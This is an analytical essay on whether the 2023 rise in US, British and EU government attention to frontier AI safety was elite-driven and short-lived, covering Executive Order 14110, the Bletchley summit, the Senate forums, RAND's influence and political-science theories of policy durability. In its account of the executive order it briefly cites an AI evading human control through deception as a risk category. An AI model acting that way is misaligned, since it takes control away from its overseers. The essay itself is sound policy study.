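# Was the 2023 surge in government attention to frontier AI safety elite-driven and shallow?

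## What happened in 2023, and what is the claim about it?

In 2023 the United States, Britain and the European Union turned their attention to the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, whose risks researchers understand least. Heads of government met the chief executives of AI companies, pledges and a US executive order followed, and two governments founded public bodies to test new models. By early 2025 the United States had revoked the order, and several of the same governments preferred to talk about growth and national competition. Observers disagree about why the 2023 surge, the rise in government attention from that spring to the end of the year, faded so quickly. One explanation is that a few people at the top created the surge and it never had much support below them.

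### The events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) credits it with record growth for a technology product. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn (2023) reported on it on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later passed 31,000.

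On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the text and the best-known signatories, and MeriTalk's *Leading AI experts warn on risk of extinction* reports more than 350 signatories.

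Governments acted next. On 21 July President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies pledged to test their systems before release and to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while the administration promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation.

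In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December, which Miller (2023) catalogued in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. More than 60 senators attended the first, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), to hear Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, among others. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that the executives loosely endorsed regulation, but that there was little agreement on what it should contain.

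On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It covered subjects from workers' rights to biosecurity, but the important part for frontier AI was a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Companies training models that pose such risks would have to notify the government and share their safety-test results.

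Days later, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park, according to Lewis's *The public has been shut out of the AI debate*. The summit produced a joint declaration, and Sunak's government used the summit to launch an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political deal on the AI Act, the only step in this sequence that would become binding legislation.

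The turn came early in 2025. On 20 January, his first day in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order (notes to the US Code, Counsel Stack). In a further order, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). In February, the summit series that had begun at Bletchley continued in Paris as the "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance criticised hand-wringing about safety and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Britain then changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. Months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

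### Two claims in one

The 2023 surge was elite-driven if office-holders, executives, advisers, experts and funders started and steered it, with voters and mass organisations playing little part. It was shallow if the attention was likely to fade once those few people left or lost interest. Durable attention survives a change of leaders because law, budgets, organisations or voters sustain it. Whether the surge was elite-driven and whether it was shallow are separate questions, so it could have been both, only one, or neither.

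| Who started it | Shallow | Durable |
|---|---|---|
| Elites | A few insiders put the issue on the agenda, and it drops off when they go | A few insiders begin, and statutes, budgets or staff carry the policy on without them |
| The public | Alarm forces politicians to respond, then passes before legislators enact anything | Voters or mass organisations demand action and punish politicians who abandon it |

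Government attention to frontier AI safety could last even if only a few people started it. A prime minister with a year left in office can set up an agency, which then has a budget and staff with careers to protect, and companies get used to dealing with it. A statute is harder still to remove, because repealing it takes a majority, just as passing it did.

Low public interest does not settle whether the surge was shallow either. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is separate from their opinion on it. A person can favour strict rules on AI in a survey but vote on the price of food. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI risk, points out that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low, and argues that elites and institutions largely determine policy on such issues.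 That makes it easy for a few insiders to introduce a policy and for their successors to remove it. But the successors would need a reason to remove it, and a policy that hardly anyone has heard of may not be worth attacking.

In an article in the British magazine Spiked on 15 November 2023, Norman Lewis accepted that the surge was elite-driven but not that it was shallow. He put the first point in extreme terms, arguing that politicians had fixed the agenda without consulting the public and that Biden's order was "equivalent to a monarchical decree". But he expected that order to prove far more consequential than the "toothless" Bletchley Declaration.

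His forecast has held up poorly. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, while the institute that Sunak launched at the supposedly toothless summit was still operating in 2025 under its new name. The Declaration was a non-binding instrument, meaning that no court or regulator could enforce it. The company pledges of July 2023 were also non-binding, as JD Supra's *Tech giants pledge responsible AI* notes. The executive order was binding, but Trump could still revoke it with one signature, so a measure's legal force is a poor guide to how long it will last.

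### The claim at its strongest

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, has made the fullest case that the surge was both elite-driven and shallow. He began with *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published on 3 December 2024, before Trump took office. There he judged that the opening ChatGPT created had been too small for the ambitions of those who tried to use it. He made the case more sharply in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, published on 17 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, where he wrote of the "fleeting victories of 2023".

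Leicht's main example is Sunak, whose repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates, in Leicht's account, led him to both the British institute and the Bletchley summit. The method worked because politicians in 2023 knew how little they knew about AI. They wanted briefings, good explanations were scarce, and the experts who could supply them were able to present their policy proposals at the same time. By 2025 politicians believed they understood the subject, and they could look up which side an expert had taken in earlier disputes.

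Leicht then asks what might have kept politicians committed after the briefings stopped, and finds very little. People support safety rules in polls but don't list AI safety among their priorities, while opponents of the rules can appeal to growth, less bureaucracy and American supremacy. The safety movement grew out of effective altruism, a community devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. Leicht traces the lack of lasting political support to a decision by both movements to be an "elite movement" with little to say to the general public.

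No party had adopted the cause either. Leicht could not name a notable Democrat who had campaigned on the Biden administration's record in AI regulation, and few Democrats objected to Vance's speech in Paris. A policy can sometimes pass quietly with votes from both parties, but in his view only if it carries little political risk, and supporting safety policy had become risky for Republicans.

The cause therefore lacked a constituency, meaning an organised group that gains from a policy and will make sacrifices to defend it. A favourable poll doesn't amount to one, and neither do people who dislike AI for separate reasons. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities protesting against a data centre and researchers reporting on the singularity.

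The Senate's record fits this picture. When the forums ended in December 2023, Mike Rounds, one of the hosts, told the press that the committees should now take over. By the following May, Schumer's group had issued a guidance document for federal policy. The Irish Times column *To make artificial intelligence safer use it more* (2024) focused mainly on the document's support for research and for keeping ahead of China. The columnist thought the safety movement had "probably peaked in March 2023" with the pause letter. That date is too early for government attention, since every official measure of 2023 described above came later, but he saw the loss of momentum well before Trump's election.

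Attendance also suggests that senators' attention was shallow. Musk and Zuckerberg had drawn more than 60 senators to the first forum. At the eighth, on "doomsday scenarios", Schumer asked seventeen guests to state their probability of catastrophe in thirty seconds or less, and Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts who came to any part of it. This is limited evidence, because the room was unusually full for that session and congressional staff were among those present.

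According to the strong version of the claim, the governments of 2025 had little support to lose. Few people had pressed for the 2023 measures, most voters gave AI safety low priority, Congress had little legislation to defend, and the companies' promises had been voluntary.

Britain doesn't fit the claim easily. If attention there depended on Sunak, it should have ended when he lost office in July 2024, but Leicht himself observed that December that the new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of its predecessor's safety commitments.

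### The denial at its strongest

Someone who rejects the claim can accept that elites began the surge. They dispute that it was shallow, because those elites left behind a law in Europe, testing bodies in London and Washington, and staff who had learned to examine advanced models and stayed after the ministers left.

Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter from the weeks between Trump's election and his inauguration, comes close to this position. It grants that the debate had cooled a great deal since 2023, but gives one reason that the shallow reading overlooks, that the advocates had got much of what they wanted. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their most powerful models to the British institute or its American counterpart before release. The newsletter says the disputes of 2023 over existential risk "did change things", through new institutions and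 research. If that is right, some of the quiet of 2024 reflected success, as the subject passed from prime ministers to technical staff, and counting speeches or headlines will make durable attention look shallow. Air Street Press could not yet know, however, how the American institute would fare under the new government.

Some of Leicht's own writing also supports the denial. In December 2024 he called the safety institutes the main positive lesson of the period, saying they had built expertise and drawn far less opposition than regulation did. He warned that they remained vulnerable wherever governments tied them to contested policies. In September 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he credited popular support for AI regulation with helping to defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down. This is in tension with his complaint in February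 that public support gave politicians no reason to act. But he adds that worries about frontier AI are not the main reason the public wants regulation, so the vote is better evidence of a constituency for regulating AI in general than of one for frontier safety.

The same caution applies to state legislation. Kraus lists 18 new California laws, a Texas act and a Utah bill as signs that efforts to reduce risk had not disappeared, but the Utah bill concerns mental-health chatbots, which are quite different from what the delegates discussed at Bletchley.

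### Reports of the retreat

Many accounts of 2025 describe the turn away from safety without claiming that the earlier attention was shallow. Whittlestone writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that policymakers' interest "waxed and waned dramatically", and lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible causes. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports a "total reversal" in the US federal stance and a growing chill in the EU. Kraus, writing on 11 August 2025, attributes the turn mainly to the Trump administration, along with geopolitical rivalry, industry pressure and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. None of this shows that the surge was shallow, since a policy with deep support can also end when its supporters lose an election or a stronger interest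 prevails.

France shows why the difference matters. In late 2023, at the height of the surge and a year before Trump's election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. France had itself proposed extending the Act to such models 18 months earlier. Emmanuel Macron was president both times, so a change of leader can't explain the switch. Kraus connects it to Mistral, a French AI company that raised 105 million euros in June 2023. Mistral gave the opponents of regulation a constituency. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company.

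## Who set the 2023 agenda?

Small groups of people made the decisions behind Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the Senate's AI forums, and most of their names are public. It is harder to establish who persuaded them, but the record shows who announced each step, who had the power to stop it, and where unions, campaigners or voters were involved.

### The executive order

In early April 2023, Biden and several advisers watched an aide in the Oval Office ask ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song. The advisers included White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, his deputy Bruce Reed, and science adviser Arati Prabhakar. According to Diamond's CNN report from that June, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Biden had reminded them by the end of the meeting that AI should be a top priority.

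Zients's office steered the work that followed. Senior officials met two or three times a week, and AI came up regularly at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers. Zients had only arrived in February, and several people familiar with the effort credited him with its pace. The administration had already published a 73-page Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, but people who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried that it was paying too little attention to AI until ChatGPT changed its priorities.

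White House officials decided which companies to involve. Prabhakar invited four chief executives to a meeting on 4 May for what she called "a frank discussion of the risks", according to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023). The readout from the White House (2023) names ten officials, including Vice President Kamala Harris, Zients, Reed and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The only outsiders it lists are Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden also stopped by. Meta's Zuckerberg was not invited, and an official told Fortune (2023) that the meeting was for companies then leading the field, especially in consumer products. By July, Meta was one of the seven companies making pledges at the White House. Zients and Reed had worked to persuade the companies to sign, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) recounts.

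The administration heard from other outsiders too. In June, Biden met academics and civil-society advocates in San Francisco. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* cites aides who said that Barack Obama called or met company leaders, advocates and researchers on the administration's behalf and discussed AI with Biden over lunch.

Biden's staff say the push for the order came from Biden himself. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Zients recalling that the president told him "we can't move at a normal government pace". Reed told the reporters that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to his worries. Both men worked for Biden and were speaking to the press as he prepared to sign, so they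 had good reason to put him at the centre. Biden's schedule gives their account some support. His cabinet discussed AI at two meetings and his science advisory council at two more, and a review of the final text planned for 30 minutes lasted 70, in a week that included a mass shooting in Maine and war in Gaza.

Before the signing, only Biden could stop the order outright, though a determined department might have slowed it down. The companies could not block it, because Biden used the Defense Production Act, an existing statute, to make them share their safety-test results. To stop it, Congress would have had to pass a new law and, if Biden refused to sign it, override his veto. After the signing, Reed's office kept control of the policy. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), Reed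 convened the council of senior officials in January 2024, and they reported on what their agencies had done.

Organisations with large memberships also lobbied the White House on AI. Boak and O'Brien describe significant pressure from the Democrats' allies, including labour and civil-rights groups, to address harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union, for instance, met officials to argue for holding "tech billionaires accountable". These demands relate to the parts of the order about workers and discrimination. None of the groups in Boak and O'Brien's account asked for companies to report on their most powerful models.

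Voters had a more indirect influence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the White House science office until 2022, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear". Specialists had worried for years, and Congress and the White House sped up once the public worried too. If he is right, public alarm helped create the opportunity for government action, even though nobody had organised it into a demand.

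### RAND and the order's safety provisions

The request for reports on powerful models did have advocates outside government. The best documented are at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that runs four research centres for the federal government. On 19 September 2023 its senior information scientist Jeff Alstott, who had earlier worked on technology policy in the White House, put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked for:

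- reports to the government on computing clusters big enough to train powerful AI, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips;
- security rules against theft for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any existing system;
- independent assessments of such models before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe one;
- a protected channel through which companies and agencies could share safety problems;
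- identity checks on customers who buy gene-synthesis services or machines;
- screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences.

Forty-one days later, Biden signed an order that used the same figure, 10^26, as its main compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model.

In a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released the following September, Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, alleged that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order, especially in its section on safety. He also alleged that the order adopted all six of Alstott's proposals, and he cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. He said a RAND spokesperson had admitted only to making initial recommendations for some provisions.

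Cruz's letter is partisan, also accusing the administration of using AI policy to censor Americans, and his claim about the six proposals is exaggerated. Alstott wanted outside assessors and the option of stopping a release. Biden's order was considerably weaker, requiring companies to notify the government and hand over the results of their own tests. The shared threshold is better evidence, although officials and RAND researchers belonged to the same circle of experts and might both have taken the number from it.

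RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. So RAND and its critics agree that RAND contributed to the action, but they disagree about how much of the text it wrote.

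Matheny had worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and while there he recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) treats this as a possible conflict of interest, because the think tank got almost all its funding from a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The documents concern how he got the job, so they are not evidence that he or his former employer wrote the order. They do suggest that the same few specialists moved between the White House, Georgetown and RAND, and that someone outside that group would have had trouble getting a technical proposal into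 the draft.

### The Bletchley summit

In Britain the prime minister acted first, at least in public. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. About two weeks later, in Washington, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. Their three companies agreed the same month to give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

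Two technology investors, neither of whom had ever stood for election, took charge of much of the work. Ian Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* in April that companies should slow their race towards what he called "God-like AI". In June Sunak's government made him chair of a new taskforce, which had £100 million to spend and later became the AI safety institute. Matt Clifford, who co-founded a company that backs start-ups, became Sunak's representative for the summit alongside Jonathan Black, a senior official.

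It remains unclear whether one of them, or one of the company chiefs, suggested the summit. The dates fit Leicht's account, in which safety advocates had briefed the prime minister at the right moment, but don't show who persuaded whom. Sunak also had reasons to hold a summit without any briefing, since he wanted Britain to be a centre for AI and hosting one was an easy way to claim that role.

Rishi Sunak could go ahead without asking Parliament, since neither the summit nor the taskforce required legislation. The American government and the American AI laboratories were best placed to ruin his plan, because a summit on frontier AI would have been close to pointless without either of them, but both agreed to come.

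British unions had no part in calling the summit, and some criticised it. Just before it opened, the Trades Union Congress joined more than a hundred other organisations and individuals in signing an open letter to Sunak. They complained that he was holding a closed event about speculative dangers and had left out the workers and communities already affected by AI.

In an article on frontier AI and the public interest, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues agree that policymakers and officials drove the summit and the G7's parallel talks on AI. But they object that capabilities and testing took up most of the discussion at Bletchley, at the expense of questions about who decides when and where companies develop and deploy these systems. On that view, Sunak's control was also limited, because he chose the venue and the guests but had to react to what the companies built and when they released it.

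### The Senate forums

Schumer proposed the forums in June 2023. He ran them with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators chose whom to invite to speak.

Business leaders were the largest group at the first forum in September. They included Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Bill Gates, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Three union leaders also attended: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild of America West. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of the Latino organisation UnidosUS represented the civil-rights movement. Most of the other guests were researchers or critics of the industry, such as Deborah Raji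 and Tristan Harris.

This list is broader than the White House's in May, and Shuler's federation alone represents millions of workers. Stiehm's members were on strike that day, partly over the film studios' use of AI. Organised labour was therefore part of the politics of AI in 2023, but the unions came because Schumer had invited them, and their concern was jobs and pay. Catastrophic risk did not get its own session until the eighth forum.

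The forums had no power to pass anything, so nobody needed to block them. The committee chairs, who decide which bills advance, could wait until the meetings were over.

### Academics, companies and the debate

These accounts of meetings depend heavily on what participants chose to tell reporters. Two studies provide more systematic evidence, one from counts of newspaper articles and the other from interviews.

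In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) examined the Swedish debate by searching a press archive for opinion pieces in leading newspapers that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these among themselves and judged whether each piece's core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk at all.

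| Authors' affiliation | Articles |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 31 |
| Companies | 15 |
| Parties and public office | 14 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 10 |
| Companies and universities jointly | 4 |

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude, in findings they call preliminary, that an academic elite rather than a political one was steering the debate. The gap between them was widest on long-term risk, the subject closest to frontier AI. Academics wrote eight of the eleven articles on it, while politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. One mathematician wrote four. None of the computer scientists made long-term risk a core argument, so even among academics only a few were concerned with it.

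The study supports a narrower claim than its conclusion suggests. Academics wrote 42 per cent of the articles, the largest share but less than half. The published breakdown of risk by affiliation also contains errors. The entries for companies add up to 16 instead of 15 and those for politicians to 12 instead of 14, differences that matter with numbers this small. A more serious problem is that editors of opinion pages favour people with titles and expertise, so a sample of those pages can show which elite was the most vocal but could not have shown the public leading. Nor does a professor's article by itself put an issue on a government's agenda.

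*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines regulatory capture in the United States through interviews with 17 experts from academia, government and civil society. It defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that industry brings about by influencing policymakers. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule therefore does not meet the definition.

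In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that the industry gets its way partly by setting the agenda, meaning that companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, and set the default standards and measurements. Thirteen interviews brought up direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information that the government lacks. None of the experts spoke for a company, and these counts measure how often they mentioned a method, not how often it worked.

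The result does not prove that the companies created the surge. The interviewees mostly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and described companies spreading arguments against regulation. In 2023 the same companies were publicly asking Washington to regulate them, as Diamond notes, though with different proposals and motives. A company can welcome regulation in general and still fight over the details, which is what lobbyists work on. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. A rise of that size suggests that companies were at least partly responding to a surge that had already begun.

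### Pressure from elsewhere

The European Union is the clearest exception to the view that a few leaders reacting to ChatGPT set the 2023 agenda. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the EU had been deliberating for more than two years when Biden signed his order. The Act needed the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and of the member states, so many more people could have stopped it than could have stopped Biden or Sunak. But appointed officials wrote the first draft, and they did so before ChatGPT was released, so the proposal was not a response to widespread public alarm.

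Scientists also acted without the leading laboratories' backing. Max Tegmark, a physicist, initiated the pause letter, and companies seeking favourable regulation were unlikely to ask for a halt to their own most valuable work. Some wealthy signatories did have interests of their own, especially Musk, who launched a rival AI company that July. Other researchers opposed the letter from the start. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, Timnit Gebru and others at the DAIR Institute, a research organisation, responded that it distracted from concrete harms such as bias. The experts were therefore divided, and they were not acting on the companies' behalf. But experts are themselves an elite, so their independence counts more against the idea that industry ran the surge than against the idea that elites did.

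The unions and civil-rights groups are a stronger challenge, because they have members who vote. They arguably gave the American policy a popular base, since Biden put protections for workers and rules for frontier models into a single order, and a union that valued the protections had some reason to defend the whole order. But the groups had asked for limits on facial recognition, fair treatment by algorithms and a say for workers, so a successor could have kept those and dropped the reporting rules without giving them much to complain about.

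### Do technical rules always start with elites?

All of this may be less informative than it looks, because voters rarely call for specific technical rules, such as a standard for aircraft software or a limit on a laboratory chemical. Officials and specialists notice the problem and write the rule, and the public hears of it later, if at all. Bruinsma and colleagues cite the political scientist Sören Holmberg, who found that Swedish voters in the 1980s and 1990s took their opinions on computers and robotics from party representatives, and not the reverse.

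If that is the usual pattern, knowing that elites started a policy gives almost no indication of whether it will last. Suppose, for illustration, that elites start 95 out of every 100 technical policies that survive and 98 out of every 100 that collapse. Learning that elites started this one then raises the odds of collapse by about 3 per cent (98/95). A much stronger conclusion would require evidence that lasting policies usually begin with the public, which Leicht's examples from 2023 cannot provide.

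The objection has limits. Holmberg's finding comes from Sweden, which has strong parties, and he thought opinion much more likely to flow from elites to the public in Europe than in the United States, where other research finds legislators quite responsive to the public. An American policy with no visible demand from voters is therefore a little more unusual than a Swedish one. Some elites also hold less secure positions than others. Each of the ten officials who met the company chiefs on 4 May 2023 had either won office with Biden or served at his pleasure, and by the afternoon of 20 January 2025 none of them had a government post from which to defend the order.

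Sunak's advisers were less dependent on him. Hogarth continued to chair the safety institute after Labour won the July 2024 election, which helps explain why Britain continued the policy Sunak had begun. Clifford also kept his influence, but the new government's first large assignment for him was a plan to spread the use of AI and speed up economic growth.

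## How can shallow attention be told from durable attention?

A drop in government attention after 2023 doesn't by itself show that the surge was shallow, because politicians eventually lose interest in most issues, including many that end in permanent law. A better test is to ask what would stop a later government from undoing any policy the surge produced.

### Why attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that the public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is crucial and nobody has solved it. He described a cycle of five stages:

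1. The problem exists and may alarm experts, but most people take little notice.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem.
3. People realise what real progress would cost, including sacrifices by large groups.
4. Public interest gradually declines.
5. The issue enters a long limbo, in which interest returns only in short bursts.

In Simonpoli's (2023) summary, interest declines in the fourth stage because some people are discouraged, others feel that change threatens their position, and others are bored. By then a newer issue is usually reaching its own second stage.

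Downs would therefore have expected interest to fall after 2023, whoever had started the surge. But he also thought that the institutions governments create at the peak "almost always persist". His cycle describes public attention, so it fits a surge led from the top imperfectly. In 2023 ministers were alarmed while many voters were arguably still in the first stage. Politicians who are more alarmed than voters can drop the issue more easily when the costs become clear, though they may already have founded an institution by then.

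*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tests Downs's idea by counting the 2,071 times the US government founded, replaced or closed a federal body between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where Peters and Hogwood could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards, which supports Downs's view that issues don't fall back to where they began. Housing was an exception, as it peaked in the 1940s and its later decades were on average no busier than the 1930s. The count also measures how often governments reorganised, so it can't show how long any single body lasted.

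After a peak in attention, governments typically replaced the bodies they had just created. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. It is therefore normal for an AI institute to be renamed or restructured after a burst of attention, and the work its staff do is better evidence of whether that attention has lasted than its new name is.

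Peters and Hogwood also used Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four. It peaked before public concern only in social welfare. Decades are a coarse measure for a surge that lasted less than a year, but on this record, officials rarely set up new bodies before the public is much concerned.

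### Why some policies outlast their founders

Attention gives policymakers a short opportunity to act. The political scientist John Kingdon called this a policy window in a 1984 book, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say it is often fleeting. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), three things must happen at once: people pay attention to a problem, someone has a workable solution, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Most windows close before anyone can use them, so it helps to have a proposal ready, as RAND did in September 2023.

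Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* notes that a policy window can close because a crisis passes or key people leave. A surge led by a few people is especially vulnerable to their departure. But Kingdon used policy windows to explain how governments come to adopt a policy. How long the policy lasts depends more on what they adopted before the window closed.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed American policies over decades and found long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2010) argues that during a burst, politicians swept up in enthusiasm create institutions that can last for decades, and that they often face little serious opposition. Specialists can keep control of a subject for years if outsiders regard it as technical and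 its purpose as good.

Jones and Baumgartner would expect a surge led from the top to produce institutions that are stable until politicians who had ignored the subject begin to see it differently, and that may then collapse quickly. Those politicians might see the testing of AI models as protection against catastrophe one year and as a burden on growth another, even though the tests and the staff are the same.

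In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) studied the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that business has more power over an issue the less the public cares about it. He calls bargaining over these low-salience issues "quiet politics", in which managers rely more on their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference than on campaign donations.

Policy arrangements that get little public attention can last a long time. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) cites research on Ireland, where governments of different parties kept the same tacit bargain with American technology companies for decades. Low public attention is therefore bad for a safety policy that only imposes costs on companies, but it may do little harm to one they want to keep. *Beyond formal politics* (Heinrich) argues that companies' communications also help shape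 how much the public cares about an issue, and the executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement were among those who drew attention to the risk.

Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the political battle over a reform doesn't end when it becomes law. His book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a reform outlasts the politicians who passed it if it changes the interests of the people and companies it affects. After Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their networks and new airlines entered the market, so many companies would have lost heavily from a return to the old rules. The tax reform of 1986 created no comparable group of defenders, and later Congresses restored many of the kinds of tax breaks it had removed.

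Some politicians count on a policy's beneficiaries to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, their new public health insurance. But having beneficiaries doesn't guarantee that a policy will survive. Congress expanded health and welfare benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic and then let the expansions expire. A policy against AI catastrophe is even harder to sustain, because its benefits are spread across the whole population and nobody receives a monthly payment from it. Its most likely defenders, judging from Patashnik's argument, are the staff who run it and companies that have adapted to it.

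### Seven indicators

Together, these theories suggest seven things to check.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Shallow surge | Durable surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience rank | Share of people who name the issue, unprompted, as the most important problem | Near the bottom, or a brief peak | A steady place among the leading issues |
| Organised defenders | Groups that spend money, sue or withdraw electoral support when someone attacks the policy | Critical statements at most | Costly resistance |
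| Enforceable text | Number of people and institutions that must agree to undo the policy | One | Several, with different interests |
| Money in law | Share of the funding that legislation guarantees, and for how long | Funding at the discretion of a minister or donor | Funding for several years that only legislators can withdraw |
| Trained staff | Permanent technical posts, and the share of staff who stay after the founders leave | Short contracts and loans from other bodies | Stable teams that train their own successors |
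| Investment by regulated firms | Spending that would lose its value if the policy ended | Little beyond what firms did already | New compliance systems, and lobbying to keep the rule |
| Survival of a change of government | Whether the same duty applies a year or more after the founders' opponents take office | Revoked or unenforced | Kept or extended |

Any of these signs can mislead. Peters and Hogwood warn that war and the economy crowd out other answers to Gallup's question, so people may care about an issue they never name. Organised defenders are hard to count before a policy comes under attack, because a group has no reason to spend money defending a policy that nobody threatens. Defenders may also protect only the part that helps their own members, as the unions might have done with Biden's order.

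A growing budget isn't always a sign of political support. Spending on benefits, for example, rises automatically when more people qualify. Stuart Kasdin's research, which he discussed with the Niskanen Center, found that programmes can last longer if they are funded through the tax code or as entitlements, which the government must pay to anyone who qualifies. An institute that tests AI models is funded in neither way, so it usually has to win its money again in each budget.

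An agency can keep its staff while their work changes. Peters and Hogwood cite the US Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment while its structure changed little. An AI safety institute could move away from safety in the same way if its director kept every evaluator but moved them all to promoting exports.

Company spending is the most ambiguous indicator of durable attention. A laboratory may test its models to reassure customers, and would keep doing so without any rule. Even a company that has paid for a compliance system may prefer repeal, to save the running costs. It has more reason to defend the rule if repeal would let in competitors who had never paid for such a system.

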